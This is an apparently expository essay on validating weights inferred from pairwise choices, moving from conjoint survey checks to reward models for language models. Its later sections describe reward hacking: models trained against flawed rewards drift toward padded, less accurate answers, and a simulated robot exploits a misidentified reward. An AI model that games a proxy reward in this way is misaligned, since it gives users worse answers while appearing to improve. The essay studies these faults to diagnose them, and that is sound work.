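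Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers. A slow, evenly split comparison may mean that two answers are equally good. A rater who misses a factual error may answer quickly, because nothing seems to need checking. Survey evidence is also mixed. Genie and colleagues found that slower respondents chose more consistently. One earlier study they cite found the same, but another found that the slowest respondents were the least consistent. Eye-tracking is a more direct measure of what people looked at. In the bar experiment, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

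Researchers can also try to change attention. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* compared choices between livestock markets before and after respondents saw a reminder. The weights differed only marginally (p < 0.1), and scale did not differ significantly. Practice or tiredness could also have changed the later answers. A stronger test would be to ask a random half of raters to check the facts before choosing. If accuracy then gained weight relative to fluency, the original weights would partly reflect what raters had overlooked. The instruction might also suggest that accuracy ought to matter, so researchers could compare it with giving raters the results of a fact-check and letting them decide how much to care about accuracy.

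## Check whether the estimated weights can be trusted

An analyst can fit a choice model to any set of forced choices, even ones made by coin toss, and get a full set of weights. Checking those weights takes some extra questions and reanalysis. The checks below start with the easiest, and each misses some faults.

### Repeat a question

An analyst can repeat the first question at the end of the survey, with the two profiles swapped left and right. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), when they reran eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. People chose the same profile both times in 77% of cases on average, and in 73% to 81% of cases in each study. Answering at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

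Conjoint questions seem unusually hard to answer consistently. When the researchers asked people the same questions twice, about a week apart, 79.5% of the conjoint answers matched, compared with 87% to 97% of the answers to ordinary questions about party and policy.

Clayton and colleagues explain the mismatches with a "swapping error" model. Each respondent truly prefers one option in every pair but reports the other with probability τ. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are swapped:

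agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Rearranging this gives

1 − 2τ = √(2 × agreement − 1)

If 75% of repeated answers agree, the right side is √0.5, or about 0.707, and τ is about 0.146, so roughly one answer in seven is the opposite of what the respondent prefers.

These slips shrink every AMCE. If a share p of respondents truly prefer the profile with some attribute level, the share who report choosing it is p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ, which equals τ + (1 − 2τ)p. An AMCE is a difference between two such shares, so the first τ cancels:

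observed AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE

The correction divides each AMCE by 1 − 2τ. With 75% agreement, this multiplies the estimate by about 1.41, so an effect of 10 points becomes 14. For the agreement rates in the eight studies, the multiplier ranges from 1.28 to 1.47.

Correction can change comparisons between groups more, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found less consistent answers among younger, non-white and male respondents. Suppose an attribute has an AMCE of 10 points among older people, who make the same choice 82% of the time when a pair is repeated, and 9 points among younger people, who do so 68% of the time. After correction, the effects are 12.5 and 15 points, so the younger group has the larger effect.

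The correction enlarged about 82% of the 4,422 group differences in the eight studies, shrank 12% and reversed 5%. One study had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this. In another, a 4-point difference between men's and women's views of immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation fell to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

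Analysts can also estimate agreement in old surveys that never repeated a question. They measure how often a person picks the same side in two questions that differ on seven attributes, six attributes and so on, then extend the trend to zero differences. In all eight studies, this estimate was close to the agreement measured directly.

### Why rescaling cannot move a misattributed weight

The correction multiplies all AMCEs in a group by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratios. If the estimates wrongly assign half of accuracy's weight to length, they will still do so after the correction.

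A correction can make a misleading result look stronger. In the scholarship survey, 77% of people picked the woman, mostly to break a tie. If 75% of answers matched when the question was repeated, the corrected share would be (0.77 − 0.146)/0.707, or 88%. And if people who think sex shouldn't matter always pick the woman when forced to choose, their answers will match perfectly, so repeating the question won't expose the problem.

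The correction also assumes that changing one's answer is a mistake. In a random utility model, a person's utility varies from one occasion to the next, so a changed answer may not be a mistake. Clayton and colleagues accept that analysts shouldn't apply the correction if people choose this way and never make mistakes. They reject that possibility for typical surveys, partly because experiments show that people violate expected utility theory. But expected utility theory is about choices between risky prospects, so evidence against it doesn't show that someone who wavers between two flats has made a mistake.

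The renters in the opening example follow a logit model exactly, with AMCEs of 33 points for the shorter commute and 21 for the lower rent. If they answered every question twice, about 66% of their answers would agree, and the correction would multiply both AMCEs by 1.79. That would raise the commute's AMCE to 59 points, above the maximum of 50 for an attribute with two equally common levels in this design. If the renters always picked the flat with the higher systematic utility, the AMCEs would be 50 and 25. Reaching those values would take a multiplier of 1.5 for the commute and 1.2 for rent, so no single multiplier could correct both.

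### Repeat the questions over several days

Asking the same question twice within minutes cannot show whether both answers depended on the respondent's mood that day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared in every session with the positions and the order of the attributes shuffled. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be analysed.

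People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs designed to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Given how much people varied, these figures imply that two answers to the same hard pair would match about 80% of the time. This is close to what Clayton and colleagues found within a single survey, so the extra days may add little instability.

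On one hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, so the choice was probably close in many of these cases.

This complicates a correction that uses one error rate. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 pairs of news articles in two samples for unusually low agreement and found no reliable pattern. But a pair that is a close call for one person may be easy for another, and averaging over respondents would hide that.

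Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 88% of pairs, because 60 questions are too few to estimate the rule precisely. The short sessions therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided, but random slips by a person with constant weights would also lower the agreement.

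Neither this test nor repeating a question will detect a consistent error. Someone who always assumes that an obese patient is careless will give stable answers, and the model will assign obesity a weight that belongs to carelessness.

### Ask people how they decided

Interviews can reveal reasoning that is stable but doesn't fit the model. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues conducted the 20 kidney interviews that Flanigan and Si later coded for indecision (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute nonlinearly. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. One compared years of life first and looked at dependents only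 if the years were close.

Suppose a respondent gives one point to any patient with dependents, however many there are. If patients have zero, one or two dependents equally often, the best-fitting straight line gives half a point to each dependent. This understates the first dependent, which is worth a full point, and overstates the second, which adds nothing. The analyst can detect this by estimating a separate weight for each number of dependents, but only if the survey includes at least three different numbers.

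In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), researchers turned pairwise choices into priority weights for an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients. They did not advocate using those weights in a real exchange, partly because attributes such as age would need more than the two values they had tested.

Interviews have their own problems. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about something while explaining it. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Explaining their choices may have led participants to a better-considered view, or to a reason that played no part in the original choice. Twenty people are also too few to show how common each way of deciding is.

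### Test for interactions and order effects

An AMCE can be near zero because opposing effects cancel out, as the 8-point gain for pro-choice women and the 4-point losses for neutral and pro-life women did in the earlier example. A narrow confidence interval around zero doesn't rule this out.

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) presents a test of whether an attribute affects choices in any way, for anyone. The analyst fits a model that includes the attribute's interactions with other attributes and with respondents' characteristics, then adds up the squares of the relevant estimates. Squaring keeps positive and negative effects from canceling out. For example, effects of 8, −4 and −4 add up to zero, but their squares add up to 96.

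The analyst then needs to know how large that sum would be by chance. To find out, the analyst draws a new gender for every profile, using the survey's own random procedure, and leaves everything else, including the answers, unchanged. These new genders can't have influenced anyone's choices. The analyst refits the model, records the new sum and repeats this many times, for example 2,000. If few of the new sums are as large as the real one, gender probably mattered. The test is valid even if the model describes people's choices poorly, though a poor model is less likely to detect an effect.

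Ham and colleagues applied the test to a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose between immigrants. The AMCEs showed no clear difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe (p = 0.27), but the new test did (p = 0.042). The largest interactions involved the immigrant's education and previous trips to the United States, which could include illegal entry. In Ono and Burden's experiment on congressional candidates, the p-value for gender was about 0.9 using the AMCE and about 0.03 using the new test.

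The second result benefited from information in the experiment's presidential half. Ham and colleagues first searched that half for the attribute that interacted most strongly with gender, which was party, and gave that interaction extra prominence. This is legitimate because the presidential data are separate. For a fairer comparison, they added the same interaction to the conventional analysis, which then gave p = 0.40.

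A small p-value here doesn't show the effect's size, direction or cause. Gender would also appear to matter if some respondents used it to break ties or to guess at a candidate's policies.

The same method can test three assumptions behind an AMCE:

- Swapping the left and right profiles doesn't change which one people pick. If it does, an attribute's estimated effects on the two sides will not mirror each other.
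- Earlier questions don't affect later ones. A respondent who feels they relied too much on profession in the last pair may look at country of origin in the next one, which would show up as an interaction between the two pairs.
- People don't answer differently as they get tired. If they do, the effects of attributes will change with the number of the question.

Ham and colleagues found no significant violation in either study, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.97. Small violations could still have escaped notice.

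### Change the response format for a random subset

If the weights describe what people value, they should stay roughly the same when the way people answer changes modestly. The opt-out experiments described earlier test this by letting some respondents decline to choose. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) instead asked some respondents to rank several profiles.

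A ranking shows which profile a person prefers in every pair, so ranking four profiles gives six comparisons. In the first study, 2,211 people either chose between two profiles six times or ranked three profiles four times. Ranking made the standard errors 12% to 13% smaller. In the second study, 2,837 people saw two, four or six profiles in each of four rounds. Standard errors were 42% smaller with four profiles than with two, and 55% smaller with six. A researcher using forced choices would need about three times as many respondents to match the precision of the four-profile survey. Ranking takes longer, but ranking four profiles still gave 32% more precision per minute.

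The estimates hardly changed. None of the 20 AMCEs differed significantly between the two-profile and four-profile versions, and only two did between the two-profile and six-profile versions.

Turning a ranking into pairs requires two assumptions. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the order of A and B doesn't depend on whether C is present. Robinson and colleagues tested transitivity by later showing respondents two of the profiles again and asking for a choice. They tested independence by showing two other profiles together with a new one and asking for a ranking of all three.

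| Profiles per question | Later choice contradicted the original answer | Adding a third profile reversed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 13% | 19% |
| Four | 22% | 22% |
| Six | 22% | 25% |

The first row mostly reflects ordinary inconsistency, since people who saw only two profiles had nothing to rank. Ranking therefore added about 9 percentage points to the first kind of contradiction and 3 to 6 to the second. Excluding everyone who contradicted themselves barely changed the AMCEs. The first test can't distinguish circular preferences from slips, because a single ranking always puts the profiles in a consistent order. Cycle sums, described in the previous section, test for circularity across many pairs.

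When two formats give the same weights, the analyst can rule out only the faults that the formats don't share. Ranking, like forced choice, doesn't allow ties, so people who put women first whenever nothing else separates two candidates will do so in both formats, and the weight on gender will look robust.

### Compare inferred weights with stated ones

Analysts can also ask people how much each attribute matters to them. Robinson and colleagues compared such answers with the importance implied by the AMCEs and found that neither forced choices nor rankings clearly matched the answers better than the other.

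People often can't state their weights precisely. Keswani and colleagues interviewed participants who had chosen between patients. Most said that weighing up the attributes described their approach well, but they could give only relative weights, such as giving more weight to a successful transplant than to having dependents. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, so their stated weights could differ from the inferred ones because they were describing that policy.

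Inferred weights aren't necessarily more truthful than stated ones. They include tie-breaks, guesses and biases that people may reject on reflection, as with the Moral Machine visitors who spared executives but set the status slider to equality. Stated weights can leave out influences that people don't notice or don't want to admit. Someone forecasting choices should start with the inferred weights, but someone writing a policy on people's behalf has reason to ask whether those people endorse them.

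A large gap between the stated and inferred weights shows where to ask more. Suppose a person says that one dependent matters as much as five extra years of life, but their choices imply two years. The analyst can show them what each exchange rate would mean for several patients and ask which result they would accept. Another forced choice alone wouldn't settle which rate is right, because the inferred weights were fitted to predict that kind of answer.

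### Why good predictions do not validate weights

A common test is to fit the model to some of the choices and see how many of the others it predicts correctly. Very poor predictions indicate a problem with the model, but its weights may still be wrong even if it predicts well.

Suppose again that a rater cares only about accuracy and always picks the more accurate of two answers. One analyst's model gives all the weight to length, and another's splits it equally between length and accuracy. If the differences in accuracy and length are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, a model whose score has correlation r with accuracy predicts the rater's choice in a fraction 1 − arccos(r)/π of pairs. The correlation r is ρ for the length model and √((1 + ρ)/2) for the equal split.

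| Correlation between accuracy and length | Picks predicted by length alone | Picks predicted by equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 95% |

If a rater cares only about accuracy, and accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.95, a model that uses only length will still predict nine out of ten of the rater's choices. Testing it on more pairs of the same kind won't reveal the error, but testing it separately on the pairs where the longer answer is less accurate will, because it gets all of them wrong. Analysts should therefore report separately how often the model is right on pairs where rival sets of weights predict different choices, and collect more of these pairs if there are too few.

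Inconsistent answers make the comparison even harder. If 15% of answers are swapped, even a model with perfect weights predicts only 85% of them, so a model with 80% accuracy could be close to the best possible or have a misattributed weight. In the kidney studies, models predicted about 90% of a person's choices, yet two models of the same person disagreed on about a fifth of all possible pairs.

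Predictive scores can also measure something other than the weights. Robinson and colleagues tested their models on whether respondents would vote for one fixed candidate. The score was how often a model ranked a randomly chosen supporter above a randomly chosen non-supporter, with 0.5 as chance. The model trained on forced choices scored 0.448 and the one trained on rankings of four scored 0.627, although the two formats produced nearly the same AMCEs. Everyone saw the same candidate, so the test depended on telling respondents apart rather than on weighing a candidate's attributes. When the test candidates varied at random, the scores were 0.780 for forced choices and 0.794 for rankings.

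### Which check finds which fault

| Check | Sign of a problem | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question | Agreement near 50%, or unequal between groups | Inconsistency that shrinks weights or distorts group comparisons | Tie-breaks and guesses that stay the same |
| Repeat over days | Answers change between sessions | Passing moods and close calls | Any steady fault |
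| Interview respondents | Reasons that a weighted sum can't express | Thresholds, strict priorities and tie-breaks | How common they are, and reasons people don't know or won't admit |
| Randomisation test for an attribute | A small p-value with an AMCE near zero | Effects that cancel out | The size, direction and cause of the effect |
| Randomisation tests for order | Effects that change with position, earlier pairs or question number | Order, carryover and fatigue effects | Small violations |
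| Randomly vary the format | Different weights in different formats | Weights that depend on how people answer | Faults that both formats share |
| Ask for stated weights | A gap between stated and inferred weights | Attributes whose meaning needs further questions | Which set of weights is right |
| Predict held-out choices | Accuracy far below the ceiling set by inconsistency | A badly wrong model | Weights on the wrong attribute when attributes move together |

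## Apply the same tests to reward models

The comparisons behind a reward model resemble a conjoint experiment without randomized attributes. Language models write the answers that raters compare, so the more accurate answer may also be longer, better formatted and more confident. Raters also often have to pick one answer even if they like both equally. Developers then extrapolate further from these comparisons than most survey researchers do from theirs, because they use the resulting scores to train a new model whose answers may look quite different from the ones raters compared.

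### What the comparisons would have to satisfy

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a developer could draw causal conclusions from such data. Raters who see different kinds of answer must not differ in what they prefer. Every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing. The features the model extracts must include everything that affects the choice.

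A survey designer can meet the first two conditions by drawing pairs at random, but chatbot users usually write their own prompts. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. A reward model could learn from their choices that everyone likes jargon. The second condition fails when two features usually appear together. Complete answers tend to be long, for example, so few pairs include a short, complete one.

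Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations harm reward models, using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated picks with a rule that weighted truthfulness ¼ and instruction-following ¾, and trained reward models on only the text and the picks. They tested the models on new pairs like the training pairs, and on pairs in which the two attributes were negatively correlated.

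| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs, the usual test, falls by less than two points from the top of the table to the bottom, so it barely reveals the problem. Accuracy on the other pairs falls by almost seven points. The correlation between the two attributes is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset.

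### What preference datasets contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for attributes without choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into a row of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one row from the other in each pair. A small network called a sparse autoencoder rebuilt each difference from about four of 32 features, and a language model described each feature in words. A logistic regression then estimated how each feature related to the picks, holding length constant.

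The first steps show which preferences a dataset could measure, without using the picks. If no pair sets a religious answer against a secular one, for example, the picks can't show which people prefer. What a dataset could measure therefore depends heavily on how the pairs were written. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differ more in content.

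Some odd weights come from the human picks themselves. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what users had asked, so raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model that learns this as a dislike of sustainability could also penalize the topic in answers about insulating a house, where it is relevant.

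Other large weights reflect what raters wanted. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because the rival answer supplied harmful content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these comparisons and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no loss on other tests. The first model had learned the raters' preferences correctly, and the relabeling overrode those preferences.

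Movva and colleagues stress that these effects are correlations. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because their numerical representation of the text probably doesn't capture correctness. Headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning on LMArena, but some of that difference may be due to qualities that the 32 features don't measure.

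### Why training makes the error worse

Suppose a model writes answers of three lengths. Half its answers are 100 words long, and 40% of those are accurate. Another 49% are 200 words long, and 80% of those are accurate. The last 1% are padded to 400 words, and 30% of those are accurate. Raters care only about accuracy and choose at random when two answers are equally accurate.

A reward model that uses only length would get a weight of about 0.6 points per 100 words. It would score fairly well in a test, because the longer answer wins 69% of the comparisons between answers of different lengths. The padded answers lose to the 200-word ones three times out of four, but they appear in only 2% of all comparisons, too few to reverse the weight's sign.

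Developers then train the model to get high scores, usually with a penalty, β, for moving away from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the best solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

A smaller β means stronger training. Applying the formula to the three kinds of answer gives the following.

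| Training | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 60% |
| β = 0.6 | 25% | 66% | 10% | 65% |
| β = 0.3 | 6% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| β = 0.15 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 31% |

A little training on length, the wrong attribute, still helps because most of the longer answers it favours are also more accurate. Further training favours padded answers, which are longer but no more accurate. A developer who stopped at the second row would have evidence that the reward model works, even though it rewards length rather than accuracy.

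Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The scale of a reward model's scores therefore affects how far training moves the model being trained, even though it doesn't change how the reward model ranks two answers.

### Early evidence from robots and long answers

Tien, He and colleagues saw this happen with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, and the models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of unseen comparisons. A robot trained on the true reward fed a patient successfully 99% of the time, while one trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time. For scratching an itch, the success rates were 97% and 1%.

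The feeding error arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training examples. The spoon's distance to the mouth and the signed gap between them therefore shrank together, and the learned reward rose as the signed gap fell. The signed gap keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot was rewarded for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave the failing robot more than twice the score of the successful one, so poor training didn't cause the failure.

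For language models, the best-known early case is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. On one set of questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). They then grouped answers of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. On that set, only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27% in a dataset of conversations and 53% in one of technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit.

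They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On the first dataset, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. The judges were AI models and may have favored long answers, but that can't be the full explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48%.

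The original comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores on this dataset had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. After the same balancing, the correlation on the conversations was still 0.62, so balancing evidently doesn't remove everything that goes with length.

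More recent reward models have more varied faults. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer mathematics answers lower scores, so a blanket penalty on length would have strengthened that bias. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance on hard pairs that control for style.

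### Do people reward what they say they value?

Developers could ask raters what matters to them and compare the answers with their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with PRISM. In late 2023, its participants rated the importance of attributes of AI answers such as factuality, safety and creativity. Each participant then held about six conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis compares answers to the same prompt, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. Participants could give two answers the same rating, so forced tie-breaks don't explain the results below.

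Among the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, with the model that wrote it held constant. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. The survey had included no questions about any of these features.

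Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each attribute in three ways. The last column shows how many points an attribute's weight rose when a person placed it one standard deviation higher among their own priorities, averaged over seven attributes.

| Measure | What it means for factuality | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
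| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict which answers seem factual | 0.33 |
| Model profile | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The first row may reflect poor proxies rather than people not knowing what they value or not acting on it. A person who cares about facts has no reason to reward capital letters. The factuality proxy had almost no association with how factual participants found an answer (0.01), while length had a clearer one (0.09). The proxies for helpfulness and safety did no better. As with the unreliable accuracy grader earlier, when something people care about is measured poorly, its weight shifts to other attributes that correlate with it.

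The 0.85 also has problems, because a profile describes a model rather than the answer in front of the participant. A profile also averages over many people, so it is much less noisy than the other measures. Models that seem good on one attribute also tend to seem good on the rest (the average correlation between profiles is 0.92). Chen and colleagues therefore matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, and the average effect disappeared (−0.06). When they removed each model's general reputation, an effect of 0.29 remained, so people favour models with a reputation for the particular thing they say they want.

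The middle figure is the least certain. When Chen and colleagues resampled the participants and rebuilt the measures each time, the 95% interval for that figure included zero, and the figure didn't differ reliably from either of the other two.

Most of the gap between 0.00 and 0.85 therefore seems to come from the measurement. But the study can't entirely rule out rater error, because the richer measures rely on what participants perceived, and they perceived longer answers as more factual. If everybody mistakes length for factuality, a person who values factuality will reward models that others call factual, and all of them may be rewarding length. Only independent fact-checks of the answers, which PRISM doesn't include, could settle this.

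Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' relative priorities over the seven attributes didn't predict that weight. Asking "Do you want shorter answers?" may therefore be more useful to a developer than asking how much someone values helpfulness. However, adding the earlier requests improved predictions of which answer a person would rate higher by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, improved them by 1.11.

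### Pairs and rewrites that change one attribute

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers collect comparisons in which they control the features. One way is to rewrite answers. For example, a language model might lengthen an answer without adding content, and the developer can check whether the reward model's score changes. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares the scores of two rewrites that should have the same content but differ in length. This is better than comparing one rewrite with the original, since both rewrites will share the rewriting model's style.

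The method assumes that the rewrite changes only its target. Suppose padding an answer lengthens it by ΔL and accidentally changes its accuracy by ΔA. If the reward model's true weights are wL and wA, the test will show

apparent weight on length = wL + wA × ΔA/ΔL

If padding an answer by one unit also makes it 0.2 units less accurate, a reward model that scores only accuracy will appear to give length a weight of −0.2. Omitting an attribute from a survey causes the same kind of error. More rewrites won't help if they all reduce accuracy in the same way.

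Such side effects appear to be common. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only 43% for the overlap between intended and actual differences in an earlier method that makes minimal edits to answers. A developer can have people or a second model list the changes in each rewrite and discard rewrites that changed too much, though this works only for changes the reviewers notice.

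Rewrites used for training also need labels. A developer who pads an answer and marks the two versions as equal has decided that length is worthless. PRISM participants might disagree, since 24% of them asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. To learn what raters think of length, the developer has to show them both versions. The pairs should cover many kinds of prompt. In PRISM, people gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, so a weight measured on small talk may not apply elsewhere.

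### Filtering pairs by attribution

Wang, Lu and colleagues try to find suitable pairs of answers instead of creating them by editing. They start with a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and have a language model write questions where that criterion might matter. Several models answer each question. An AI judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion, then scores the answer's overall quality without seeing the criterion.

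The first filter keeps a question only if answers that meet the criterion also get moderately better overall scores. The second compares the two answers in a pair. Write ΔA for the gap between them on the criterion and ΔB for the gap in overall quality. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attribution ratio is

AR = ΔA/max(ΔA, ΔB)

The method discards pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and requires both gaps to be positive, on the assumption that a large overall gap with a small gap on the criterion must come from something else. Some made-up pairs show what this filters out.

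| The preferred answer cites sources and is also | ΔA | ΔB | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all other ways | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Much clearer | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Longer, which the judge ignores | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Ruder, which the judge dislikes | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The ratio detects the clearer answer but misses the other two. A difference that the judge ignores doesn't affect ΔB, and one that it penalizes makes ΔB smaller. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to write at length or to be rude. One published example has this weakness. The user wants several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the preferred answer offers ten varied phrases while the other offers five similar ones. The pair's ratio is 1.0, although the preferred answer is also about twice as long.

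The filters select useful training data. On a test of following instructions, a model trained with both filters scored 35.0%. Removing the attribution ratio lowered this to 31.3%, and also removing the first filter lowered it to 28.7%. The same model scored 25.7% before this training and 32.3% after training on a larger set of human comparisons. Each figure comes from one training run. The trained model improved, but we can't tell from these results whether it learned the intended criterion or something correlated with it. The same AI model gave both scores, so its blind spots probably affect both. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a way to rank pairs, not as the share of a preference that the criterion explains.

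### Ties and written reasons as labels

Ties can separate the weights of two attributes when ordinary picks can't. Suppose accuracy and length always rise together by the same amount in a dataset. The picks then determine only the sum of their weights, say 2. If raters call two equally accurate answers of different lengths a tie, the weight on length must be zero and the weight on accuracy must be 2. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed "tie training" to counter such false correlations in a 2026 conference paper, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites in its work on debiasing reward models.

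The calculation works only if a tie means that the difference doesn't matter. A rater may also choose "tie" because both answers are bad, because one answer's accuracy offsets the other's clarity, or because checking the facts would take too long. A tie of the last kind would teach the reward model that accuracy doesn't matter. Separate buttons for these cases would reduce the confusion, as they would in a survey. Many existing datasets, including the Chatbot Arena votes, contain ties but don't make these distinctions.

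Raters can also write down why they chose an answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of both answers before picking one. With only two options, a model can pick correctly for a bad reason. For three such models, between 26% and 44% of correct picks came with a critique that didn't match the main points of a human critique.

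They therefore gave a reward model extra credit in training when it picked correctly and its critique matched the human critique. Its accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when only the pick counted. They then trained a chatbot with each version. AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-matching version in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, even though the first wrote shorter answers. This is better evidence than benchmark accuracy alone, because it comes from answers written after training.

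But human reasons may repeat the raters' own mistakes. PRISM participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in their choice. These ratings were strongly associated with how well the chosen answer seemed to perform on that attribute (0.55), but hardly at all with its measured advantage in length (0.03 after controlling for perceived performance). A rater who finds a long answer more informative will write "more informative". The reward model then learns a better description of what the rater perceived, but length may still have produced that perception.

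### Separate scores and what they leave behind

A reward model can also give separate scores for different attributes or aims, which lets developers drop one or change its influence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. When each group of raters saw only its own kind of prompt, every model they tried got less than 55% right on the other kind. When the groups' prompts overlapped, a model with a separate output for each aim did clearly better than one with a single output, so the separate outputs helped but still needed varied data. The developers also had to know which aim each rater had in mind, which ordinary datasets rarely record.

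Subtracting an unwanted attribute is riskier than it sounds. Suppose a reward model already scores answers by accuracy alone, and accuracy and length each have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5. A developer who fits the scores on length finds a slope of 0.5, concludes that the model is biased, and subtracts it:

new score = accuracy − 0.5 × length

The new score penalizes length, even though the raters didn't mind it. If both attributes are normally distributed, the training formula above implies that the original score would have raised average accuracy by 1/β and length by 0.5/β. The "corrected" score raises accuracy by only 0.75/β and leaves length unchanged. The developer sees that answers have stopped getting longer, but may not notice that the accuracy gain is a quarter smaller.

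In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) instead suppress neurons inside the reward model whose activity correlates with listed attributes such as length, editing fewer than 2% of the total. This made reward models less sensitive to several attributes at once without lowering their benchmark scores. The method still requires a list of suspected attributes, and a neuron that responds to length may also carry information about completeness.

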